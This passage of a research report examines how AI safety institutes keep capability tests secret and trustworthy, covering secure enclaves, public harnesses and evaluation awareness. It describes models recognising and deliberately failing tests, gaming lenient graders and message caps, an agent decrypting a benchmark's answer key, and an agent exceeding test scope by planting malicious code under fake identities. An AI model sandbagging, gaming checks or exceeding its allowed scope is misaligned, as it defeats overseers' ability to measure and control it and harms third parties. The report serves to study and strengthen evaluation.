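Allowing three attempts also hides some of the difference. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the scores would correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% on a single attempt. After ten attempts, both versions would succeed more than 99% of the time. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gap wouldn't close as much, but the cuts would still hinder an attacker who can keep trying less than a single-attempt test would suggest.

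A tester could check whether the reduction is broad by giving both versions several other hacking tests, including secret ones unlike Moonshot's. A real loss of hacking skill should lower scores on most of these tests while leaving ordinary programming ability about the same. A drop only on tasks like those in Moonshot's test would suggest the cuts had a narrow effect.

Outsiders have a starting point for this in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports July tests of the older model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but never managed to run its own code in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models ran their own code in 20 tasks on average. In an attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got through an average of 17 of the 32 steps and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

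Running the same tests on K3.1 Pro would show how much more capable it is than K3, but measuring what the cuts achieved would require the version without them. Moonshot has not said it will release that version, though a government tester could ask for private access to it.

The tester should also read the transcripts. If K3.1 Pro works on a task and gets stuck, it may lack the skill, but if it declines to start or stops just before the final step, it may still have the skill.

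A tester could also train the released model on a few hundred hacking tasks and see whether its score recovers. A quick recovery would suggest, but not prove, that the model had kept the skill. In the CTF-Dojo experiment, a few hundred examples also raised the scores of models whose skills nobody had suppressed. The tester would need to give the same training to a comparable model that had never had the skill and see whether K3.1 Pro improved faster.

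An attacker can do the same training on a model with public weights. If a few hundred examples are enough to restore the missing 9.5 points, the cuts offer little protection, whether or not Moonshot removed the skill completely.

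## Keeping a test secret while running it on a company's model

To test a closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, a tester usually has to send each question to the company's servers, where the model processes it as plain text. Encrypting the connection prevents eavesdropping, but the company can still read the questions.

The tester could avoid this by asking for a copy of the model, but companies guard those closely. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside tester who has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model so that a test could be kept secret.

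### What reaches the company

Test questions are less useful to a company without the answers, but a careless tester can easily send both. When grading needs judgment, Inspect by default has the model being tested grade its own replies, which means sending the target answers to the company that runs the model. The tester can prevent this by using an open model on its own machines as the grader.

Fine-tuning also reveals answers to the company. AISI wants to train companies' models further to find out the most they can do, for example on question-and-answer sets from the field it is testing. If it does this through the company's interface, the company receives both the questions and the answers. AISI keeps these training tasks separate from the test tasks to avoid overestimating the model, which also keeps the test answers out of the training files.

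Agent tests reveal the most to the company. Each time a model runs a command on a practice network, the harness sends the output back to the company's servers so that the model can decide what to do next. After a few hundred commands, the company has a fairly good description of the network and, if the attack succeeds, a worked solution written by its own model.

### Test questions typed into ChatGPT

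*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers had leaked about 4.7 million test items from 263 datasets to OpenAI. It examined 212 papers whose authors had run GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between late November 2022 and early October 2023. In 90 of them (42%), the researchers had used the ChatGPT website. The study counted only website traffic as leaked because OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what people typed there, while OpenAI promised not to train on data sent through its API, the interface that other programs use.

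The total is a rough estimate. Balloccu and colleagues assumed that each paper's authors had used a whole dataset unless the paper mentioned using only part of it, which may make the total too high. When several papers used the same dataset, the researchers counted only the largest leak, which may make the total too low.

The study showed that OpenAI could have trained on these items, not that it did, and many of the datasets were already public. But the problem it identified also applies to secret tests. People type in a test question with instructions for answering it, and sometimes with the right answer, so the result closely resembles a training example. They may also reword or shorten the question, which makes it harder to recognise, even for a company that wants to remove test questions from its training data.

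AISI's canary strings may not help keep a test secret when it is run on a company's model. The string is in the test's files, and a harness normally sends the model only the question. AISI could add the string to every prompt, but that would tell the model it was being tested.

### Relying on promises

Most of the protection for secret tests has come from promises. In October 2024 AISI wrote that effective testing requires evaluators to protect the integrity of their tests, "for example, through non-logging guarantees", which are promises by a company not to keep a record of the prompts. AISI did not name any company that had given one.

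Google DeepMind says that zero-logging and contracts have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). But Messing and Isaac also co-wrote *Double Blind Evals*, which warns that prompts could leak by accident despite these safeguards. For example, an engineer investigating a crash might save the request that caused it, and a colleague might later add the saved file to a training set.

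The tester can't see whether the company has kept its promise, but could include a few decoy questions that mention an invented fact, such as the name of an imaginary enzyme, and ask the company's later models about it. A correct answer would be strong evidence of a leak, but a wrong one would prove very little, because the company's staff could have read the real questions and written similar ones.

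UK AISI's internal precautions include need-to-know access, code names, and having people try to break into its systems. These make AISI less likely to leak its questions or a company's secrets, but they don't protect the copy of the questions that the company receives. In July 2026, AISI used AI models to search its research platform for security mistakes. On 1 October it published an update on recent security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

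A tester can also limit the damage by recording which company has seen which questions, since a question that OpenAI has seen may still be secret from Google. AISI had just over 600 chemistry and biology questions in 2024. If it used 100 at a time, it could test each company's models six times without repeating a question. The scores would be noisier, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points for a model that gets 70% right, compared with 1.9 if AISI used all 600. By the sixth test, the company would also have a very good idea of the kind of question AISI asks.

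### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is protected hardware that runs agreed code on data the machine's operator cannot read. The tester sends in its questions, the company sends in its model, and neither can see what the other sent.

Suppose AISI wants to put 300 secret biology questions to a company's unreleased model. With PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, the process would go roughly like this:

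1. Each side makes a mock version of its secret. AISI might supply five questions about baking bread in the same file format, and the company a small public model that accepts the same inputs.
2. AISI writes the code for the test and tries it out on the mock versions. It submits the code together with rules about how the enclave may use each secret and who will receive the results.
3. Both sides read the code and approve it. The company checks that the code can't copy its model out of the enclave, and AISI checks the same for its questions.
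4. Both sides ask the enclave for an attestation, which is a signed record of the software it is running, and compare it with what they expected.
5. AISI sends the questions and the company sends the model, each over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. The enclave puts the questions to the model.
7. The enclave sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients, deletes everything else and shuts down.

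Without the attestation, AISI would be sending its questions to somebody else's computer with no proof of what software it was running. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to make a signing key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate showing that the key is genuine. As the machine starts up, it hashes each layer of software before running it, and the chip signs the hashes.

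AISI can then build the same software from its public source code and check that the hashes match. If someone had added a line that forwarded the questions to the company, the hashes would differ and AISI would send nothing. AISI puts a random number in its request so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. The attestation also contains a fresh encryption key, which ties the connection to the enclave AISI has just checked.

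The chip encrypts everything in the machine's memory while the test runs. Trask and colleagues argue that the machine's owner could read the questions only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer.

This assumes that both sides can read all the code, but a company may have trade secrets in the software that runs its model. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting the company black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data anywhere. AISI would then know that the hidden code couldn't leak the questions, even without knowing what that code did.

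The rules about results matter too. If the company received the model's full answers, it could work out most of the questions from them.

### The 2024 trial

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Neither side risked a real secret, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio replaced AISI's questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither side.

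With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the model and data into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96% of the time working out what to run and approving it.

A real test would take much longer to agree on. The participants were approving a tiny test of public material, and everyone could see how the model was built. Some still found the technical detail excessive and wanted something like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure site.

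### The Gemini pilots

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first pilots with real secrets. Two organisations separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The reserve belongs to AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Only AVERI could decrypt the prompts and the model's responses, and its staff graded the responses. Singapore's institute used its own secret prompts to try to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

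OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes complete mutual secrecy, in which neither tester could see the model's weights and Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Isaac and colleagues also state flatly that Google cannot see the prompts.

The technical report on the pilots gives a more cautious account. Google found it too difficult to run Gemini using only open-source components, so neither AVERI's inspection nor the approved-list check could cover all of the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The uninspected code was part of the software running the model, so it may well have handled the prompts in readable form.

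AVERI also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and compare the hashes itself, because each build includes a private signing key. The source code is public, though, and outsiders have validated the build process. Finally, Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

Google therefore owned the model, the cloud, the attestation service and the uninspected code. It could have tried to steal the prompts at several points, so AVERI had to rely on Google's honesty, much as it would with a no-logging promise. There is no sign that Google tried. The pilots protected much better against accidents, because the prompts never entered the ordinary logs, from which they might have ended up in training data.

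Running the enclave on another company's cloud, as in 2024, would reduce this dependence, but Google would then have to send an encrypted copy of Gemini to a competitor's data centre.

The technical report gives no scores, so the pilots are evidence about the method, not about Gemini's safety. They also don't show how much the extra secrecy helps. A tester could find out by splitting a secret test in half at random, sending one half through the company's ordinary interface and using the other only in enclaves. If the company's later models did better on the half sent through the ordinary interface, some of those questions had probably leaked.

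Secrecy also hinders safety work. AISI normally gives each developer detailed findings about its model, but in these pilots Google couldn't see which prompts had produced a harmful response. That makes it harder for Google to fix the problem or to object that AVERI graded a response wrongly. A tester could show the developer a few of the failures and stop using those prompts.

Larger models will be harder to test this way. The pilots used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes. Storing it would require at least 13 of these chips, and running it would take more memory. Trask and colleagues want to link many chips together, but the team behind the 2024 trial had warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model.

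They don't think the computing slowdown is the main obstacle, since enclaves slow these chips by less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review take most of the effort.

CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes it as covering tests where the data, model or questions have to stay confidential. NIST gives national security as one reason for confidentiality, but its examples of what CAISI might measure are gains in workers' productivity, so the agreement may have little to do with dangerous capabilities at first. No AI company is a party to the agreement.

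### Flaws in the hardware

Enclaves have had security flaws. The 2024 team lists several kinds of attack, including side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers a secret from clues such as how long a calculation takes, and fault injection, in which the attacker makes a chip malfunction, for example by disturbing its power supply. A data centre's owner is unusually well placed to carry out such attacks because it has physical access to the machines.

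The worst failure would be a leak of the secret numbers in a chip. Anyone who had them could sign a false attestation for an ordinary computer, and AISI would send its questions there, believing it was an enclave. Testers also have to trust some of the chip's lowest-level software, which the manufacturers keep closed, although testers can refuse outdated versions.

Even with these flaws, an enclave is probably an improvement for the tester, which now sends the same questions to the company in plain text. The company has more to lose if the enclave is on somebody else's machines, because it may never have let its model leave its own servers.

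### Tests that need tools or a network

All of this is simplest when the test is a list of questions. A hacking test is harder because the model needs tools and a network to attack, while an enclave is safe only if it limits where its software can send data.

The tester could put the whole practice network inside the enclave, but both sides would then have much more software to review, and the model under test would be trying to break into some of it. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help, because if a model tampered with its harness, the hashes would no longer match and the machine would stop.

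This seems optimistic. They say the machine hashes the software as it loads, and they warn that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the chip had signed the hashes. A model that hacked into the machine might be able to do the same.

The model could instead stay in the enclave and attack a practice network on the tester's machines through an encrypted connection. The company wouldn't see the traffic, but it would worry that somebody could use the connection to copy its model. Capping the data sent over the connection would help a lot, since an agent's commands usually come to a few megabytes and the weights of even a small commercial model take up gigabytes.

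Neither arrangement works for a test on the live internet. AISI used to allow internet access by default in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 9 of 43 runs of one challenge, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it.

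AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its tests. This also helps keep the tests secret, because an agent with internet access can paste part of a task into a search engine or upload it to a public website. The change should make the tests easier to move into an enclave, too.

### When the company says no

An enclave is useless if the company won't put its model in it, and AISI cannot force a company to do so. Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had given access to similar American organisations.

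Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, and that a British official confirmed it. An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. According to Kelly, the models affected included Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

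On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the US government had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American companies can now give AISI early access, but they are not required to.

Better technology would probably not have changed any of this. An enclave stops a tester from copying a model, but AISI can test a model through the company's interface without holding a copy. The White House wanted to go first. Ticong also points out that AISI was able to test the previous model, Mythos 5, even though the US government had restricted it to selected American organisations.

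In September, AISI could instead have tested Claude Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer. Fable 5.1 was on general sale and is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards. But those safeguards would have blocked many of the questions AISI wanted to ask about hacking and biology, and an ordinary customer doesn't get a special promise that the company won't log the questions.

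## What a public harness gives away

Even if an enclave hid every question from the company, anyone could still download Inspect, the software that runs the test. A company can study Inspect before AISI tests its model, and the model's training data probably includes some of Inspect's code. That code contains no secret questions, but both the company and the model may learn something from it that changes a score.

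### What a developer can read in Inspect

Inspect's documentation shows how a typical agent test begins and ends. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* gives the default prompt, which describes the model as "a helpful assistant attempting to submit the best possible answer". The model finishes by calling a tool named "submit" and, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, gets one attempt unless the tester allows more. UK AISI also publishes a sample hacking task in which the model is told that it is playing Capture the Flag and is given a command line and a to-do list. The scorer checks the model's answer for the flag.

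A developer could use some of this to raise its model's score. The sample task's scorer, "includes", passes any answer that contains the target. On the leap-year question, a model could submit ten different numbers and pass if one of them was right. A developer who knew a tester used this scorer could train its model to hedge this way. The trick wouldn't work on a flag, which is too long to guess, and a tester who read the answers would notice the hedging.

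A developer who wants a low score would be more interested in the limits. UK AISI's *Agent Basics* advises testers to always cap the messages, text or time an agent may use, in case it gets stuck in a loop. If a developer knew that a test stopped after 50 messages, it could train its model to work so slowly that the model would still be exploring the network at message 50. The cap isn't in the public code, because the tester chooses it for each test. But the developer can count the messages that reach its servers the first time AISI tests one of its models.

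### What a model can recognise

To fail a dangerous-capability test on purpose, a model only has to detect that it is being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly recognised the official emissions test, which followed a published procedure, and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test.

An artificial-looking task can make a model suspect a test, but it is an unreliable sign of one. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports that two Claude models voiced suspicion of a test about 1% of the time when given harmful requests from real users.

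Suppose one hacking request in 10,000 comes from a tester, and every test looks artificial, but so does 1% of real requests. If the model deliberately failed every request that looked artificial, it would fail about 100 real users for each test, and the developer would soon hear about it. But if every test contained a sentence that appears in only one real request in a million, the model could deliberately fail only the requests with that sentence, and it would fail about 100 tests for each real user.

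A harness's default wording could reveal to a model that it is being tested. UK AISI can easily avoid this by rewriting the prompt and renaming the tools, since Inspect lets testers supply their own. Other defaults are weaker clues. AISI's *Deep Agent* describes an agent prompted to make reasonable assumptions instead of asking questions. AISI did this because nobody is there to reply during a test, but plenty of real coding agents also work alone.

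### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. AISI's choice of what to publish looks similar, with Inspect as the cipher and the secret questions as the key.

The comparison supports publishing the harness. A company sees the prompts, the tool names and the pace of the test as soon as a tester runs the test through the company's servers, so keeping the harness private would keep most of these secret only until the first test.

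But a test can fail even if its tasks stay secret. A developer with a thousand old hacking tasks can train a model on them, as in the CTF-Dojo experiment, and the model will probably do better on the next task. Cryptographic keys don't have this weakness, because each is random and knowing old ones doesn't help anyone guess the next.

Keys are also free to replace, while good test tasks are expensive.

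This weakness has more to do with test design than with software. A developer learns which subject to prepare for from an announcement that AISI tests troubleshooting in virology, not from Inspect's code. Withdrawing Inspect would therefore do little to stop teaching to the test.

### A disguised answer key

BrowseComp is a public test of how well models find obscure facts on the web. OpenAI published it with the answers in protected form to keep them from entering training data as plain text. Anthropic ran all 1,266 questions on Claude Opus 4.6, using a setup where one agent hands out work to several others.

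In March 2026 Anthropic corrected the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), better software for detecting cheating had flagged 11 answers that the model took from leaked test material. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got 8 right.

On 2 of the 11 questions, the model worked out which test it was taking and searched for the answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. Public code and a public copy of the protected answers made this possible. The model tried this on another 16 questions and failed. Anthropic didn't regard this as a safety failure, because nobody had told the model to limit its search.

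The effect on the score was tiny, but the episode shows that disguising answers protects them less than withholding them. A disguise can keep a stray copy out of training data, but it offers much less protection against an agent that has hours to search for the answers. If AISI ever publishes an old test behind a password, it should assume that capable models can read it. Its current secret tests are safer because there should be no public copy to find.

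The harness doesn't seem to have revealed that BrowseComp was a test. The oddly specific question made the model suspicious, but only after hundreds of searches had failed.

### Does the format or the task give a test away?

Researchers have measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, in several ways, and the results depend a good deal on the kind of test and the size of the model.

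For quiz questions and small models, format matters a lot in recognizing a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models whether various prompts came from a test, and why. Among models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the layout or artificial details such as made-up websites. Among models with around 12 billion parameters, the share was about 60%, and another 35% or so concerned the prompt's purpose or memories of known benchmarks. The leading models are far larger, so they may rely on format even less. A model's stated reasons may differ from what influenced its answer.

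Format can mislead researchers as well. They often look for evaluation awareness by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activity. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat, then tested it on real users' questions rewritten in the style of a benchmark, for example as multiple choice. The probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. After Devbunova retrained it on examples of both formats from both sources, the figure fell to 7.2%. Rewriting the chats in formal language without changing their structure had almost no effect. The experiment covers one model with 8 billion parameters, but it is a good reason to distrust claims of evaluation awareness that rest on probes alone.

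Dangerous-capability tests increasingly use agents, and the best evidence on agent tests comes from Petri, an open-source tool first released by Anthropic. In Petri, one model tests another by simulating the user and the computer system. Testers usually use it to look for bad behaviour, such as sabotage, rather than dangerous skills.

AISI wanted to know whether models recognise these tests by their surroundings or by the task. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They used Petri to simulate the same everyday tasks, with a system prompt and tools that closely imitated Claude Code's. Then they showed models a real record and a simulated one, and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance.

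When the imitation involved a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could distinguish it from real work. They often pointed out that the situation was unusually sensitive.

Kissane and colleagues found much the same. They showed a model one test record and one real record, and measured how often it mistook the test for the real one. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Giving Petri real system prompts, tool descriptions and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% on tests of whether a model cheats at programming. The same materials left the rate near zero on a scenario in which the model learns that it will be shut down. Rewriting that scenario to be more believable raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%.

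The closest anyone has come to isolating the harness is Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. The researchers, some of them from AISI and Anthropic, ran each model inside its developer's own coding harness instead of letting Petri invent one. The table shows how often each model mistook the test for real use:

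| Model | Harness invented by Petri | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% |

Only the changes for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are too large to be due to chance. Even with a real harness, the models nearly always recognized the test as a test and mentioned being tested about as often as before.

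Changing what the simulated user and computer wrote had a larger effect on what the models said. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the tested model criticise each of Petri's messages before Petri sent it. When they added this step to the real harness, Opus 4.7's score for voicing suspicion fell from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers also repeated AISI's experiment with everyday tasks. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 mistook the imitation for the real record less than 20% of the time, whichever technique the researchers used. The best model in AISI's earlier study did so 38% of the time. The two studies used different records, so the comparison is rough, but newer models seem to be better at spotting imitations.

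Models don't always say they suspect a test when the work is ordinary. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) gave agents routine computing tasks with tools that were sometimes unreliable. DeepSeek V4 Pro never mentioned a test in 35,095 pieces of reasoning, and MiMo-V2.5 did so in 37 of 44,240. Both may have suspected a test more often than they mentioned one.

For large models, the task and the simulated surroundings seem to be clearer signs of a test than the harness is. Keeping the harness secret would do little to disguise a dangerous-capability test, since a request to break into a practice network looks like a test whatever software runs it.

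Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the tests became more realistic. When it does, the model could look worse as well as better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model correctly says its surroundings are simulated and then misbehaves, it is harder to know whether it would do the same in real use.

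### An experiment on Inspect

None of these studies tests whether models recognise Inspect's default prompt and tool names, or whether a public harness is easier to recognise than a private one. AISI could find out by running the same secret tasks twice, once with the defaults and once with those reworded. If it ran a model with public weights on its own machines, no company would see the tasks.

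Suppose the model solves 130 of 200 tasks with the defaults and 140 with the new wording. If AISI treats these as two separate samples, the 5-point gap has a standard error of 4.7 points and could easily be luck. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) recommends comparing the results question by question. If the model solved 20 tasks only with the new wording and 10 only with the defaults, the standard error falls to 2.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from just below 0 to about 10. With 400 tasks and the same proportions, it would run from about 1 to 9.

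The new wording might simply be clearer. AISI could check by repeating the experiment on a model trained before Inspect came out in May 2024. If the new wording helped the older model just as much, recognition would be an unlikely explanation.

### What openness gains

Any harm from publishing Inspect has to be weighed against the benefit of outsiders catching mistakes. After eight months of work on more than 70 tests, Abbas and colleagues, who maintain Inspect Evals, named faulty original code as one of the main obstacles. Volunteers check each other's versions, and reviewers read the logs to make sure that a broken tool isn't making a model look incapable. The maintainers don't describe any particular bug, so it is hard to tell how much these faults had distorted published scores.

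They also run leading models on part of each new test and investigate when the result differs from the published one by more than 5%. Differences this large are fairly common because test makers don't publish all their settings.

The check is useful but crude, because contributors often cap their spending at $100 or run only 10–20% of the questions. If a model's true score is 70%, a sample of 100 questions will be off by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time, and that noise could hide a small bug.

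Settings matter even more for agents. METR (2026) tried to measure the length, in human working time, of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR believes the wording of a harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. When the prompts are public, a company that doubts a result can try the same wording on its own tasks without seeing the secret ones.

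Petri shows how an open harness can improve. AISI found that the public version often invented suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so it built a more realistic version and published its method. Kissane and colleagues then added their real prompts and tools to the public version, and Ahlqvist and colleagues released their code too. Future models may learn to recognise these improvements, but researchers found the problem because they could inspect and change the software.

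Sharing a harness also carries a risk that secrecy wouldn't necessarily remove. Abbas and colleagues warn that a mistake in a widely used collection can spread to everyone who relies on it. AISI and CAISI both use Inspect, so if they get the same score, it may be because the same bug affected both. They could guard against this by occasionally running a few tasks in different software.

Outsiders can only check code they can see. The faulty scorer that rewarded models for crashing a server belonged to one of CAISI's internal tests, so CAISI had to find that mistake itself.

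## Whether outsiders can trust results from tests they cannot see

Suppose AISI announces that a model scored 60% on a secret biology test and that PhD biologists scored 38%. Both numbers could be accurate and still mislead. The test may leave out the hardest steps in making a weapon, or the answer key may contain mistakes. The grader may reward long answers over correct ones. The testers may not have tried hard enough to get the model's best work. Even a model that answers the test questions well may not help anyone in a laboratory.

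Outsiders could find some of these problems without seeing the questions:

| What has to be right | With the harness alone | With the test design too | With the test content too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the hazard | Nothing | Which subjects and steps the test includes | Whether the questions match that description |
| Questions and answer key | Nothing | Who checked them and how often the checkers disagreed | Whether each answer is correct |
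| Grading | How the scoring code works | How often the grader agrees with experts | Whether the rubric rewards the right things |
| Effort to draw out the model's ability | Which tools and default prompts exist | The settings, time limits and number of attempts | Whether a better set-up raises the score, if they can use the model |
| Link between score and real risk | Nothing | Laboratory studies and trials with people | Not much more |

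A published design helps with every row of the table. Outsiders judging how test results relate to real risk must rely almost entirely on the design, because reading the questions doesn't show what people can do with the answers. They need the test content mostly to find mistakes in the questions and the answer key.

### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Such mistakes can be common, as an audit of Humanity's Last Exam suggests. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released this very hard public test of expert knowledge in January 2025. Later that year FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific papers, audited the chemistry and biology questions using human review and AI analysis. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers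 are wrong*.

One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key listed oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have only made five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases exclude it.

The test's makers then did their own check, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports expert disagreement of 15.4% for the whole test and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. If one dissenting expert is enough to count against a question, the 18% becomes 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to count, but even at 18%, experts reject the answer to more than one question in six in those subjects. The makers also argue that this much disagreement is normal for hard tests, since even doctors often disagree about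 complex cases. That is a reasonable defence of a question about treating a patient, but not of the one about oganesson.

Two of the makers' rules probably contributed to the mistakes in the test. Reviewers didn't have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes, and writers had to submit questions that leading models got wrong. The second rule can make a test harder, but it also lets in questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong.

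Suppose writers produce 1,000 questions, and the key is wrong for 50 of them. If models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, the rule removes those and leaves 190 sound questions. But it keeps nearly all of the 50 bad ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The final test has about 240 questions, and the key is wrong for 21% of them, up from 5%.

A government tester that throws out every question models can answer will concentrate its own mistakes in the same way.

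### Who would find the mistakes in a secret test?

FutureHouse could do its audit because the questions were public, but it couldn't audit the private set that Phan and colleagues hold back to check whether models have overfitted to the public one.

AISI's own staff and the experts it hires have to check its secret questions for errors. They may well be careful, but careful experts missed the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. The companies whose models AISI tests can see the questions but not the answer key. A wrong key usually makes a model look less capable than it is, and a company that wants a low score on a biological weapons test has no reason to report the error.

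Published scores give outsiders a rough check on a hidden test's answer key. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI reports that its human experts averaged 38% on biology questions and 48% on chemistry. A reader can't tell how much of this is due to hard questions and how much to errors in the key. But on the biology questions about troubleshooting experiments, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%. Errors in the key therefore can't affect much more than 17% of the marks on those questions, unless the models gave the same wrong answers as the key. On the full biology set, the best models reached only about 61%, so a much larger share of that key could be wrong.

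AISI could do much better than this without publishing any questions. It has more than 280 questions in each subject. It could give a random 100 of them to independent experts who haven't seen the answer key, and publish how often the experts' considered answers contradict the key. If the true rate of disagreement were 15%, the estimate would usually be within about 6 percentage points of it.

### Preregistration that outsiders can't read

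Researchers in medicine and the social sciences often preregister a study by writing down what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they collect data. AISI described an internal version of this in October 2024. Before it gets access to a model, it documents the risk models, tasks, baselines and scoring, and drafts the report, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make. Its research directors and external advisers comment on the plan.

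Preregistration should make it harder for a team with a deadline to pick whichever analysis gives the neatest result. But UK AISI doesn't preregister the final prompts, tools or model settings, because it tunes them once it has the model. Tuning is sensible because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, but it also lets testers make choices that can change a score a lot. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the agent it used for hacking tasks, and the same model's score on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

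Outsiders also can't check whether AISI kept to its plan. AISI could publish a hash of the plan before each test, as Cruz and Aji suggest for secret tasks. A reviewer with security clearance could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten the plan, then compare the plan with the report.

The plan would be more useful if it stated what score would worry AISI. Without that, a reader who learns that a model scored 61% doesn't know whether AISI would have reacted differently to 50% or 80%. In 2024 AISI said that defining such scores in advance was a long-term goal.

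### What a reporting standard can catch

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions, how the grader compares with human experts, and what result would have changed the conclusion. Testers should also include at least one example question with an answer. They may black out sensitive parts, such as the name of a pathogen, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is.

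The standard applies only to reporting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report could meet it even if the test were highly flawed, as long as readers had enough information to notice the flaws.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three company reports from spring 2025. All three had helped to write the standard, and they acknowledge that some of their judgments were subjective, though they let the companies respond before finalising them. For each company's best-reported test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. No report gave an example question, full details of how the company drew out the model's ability, or the conditions under which its conclusions would have been wrong.

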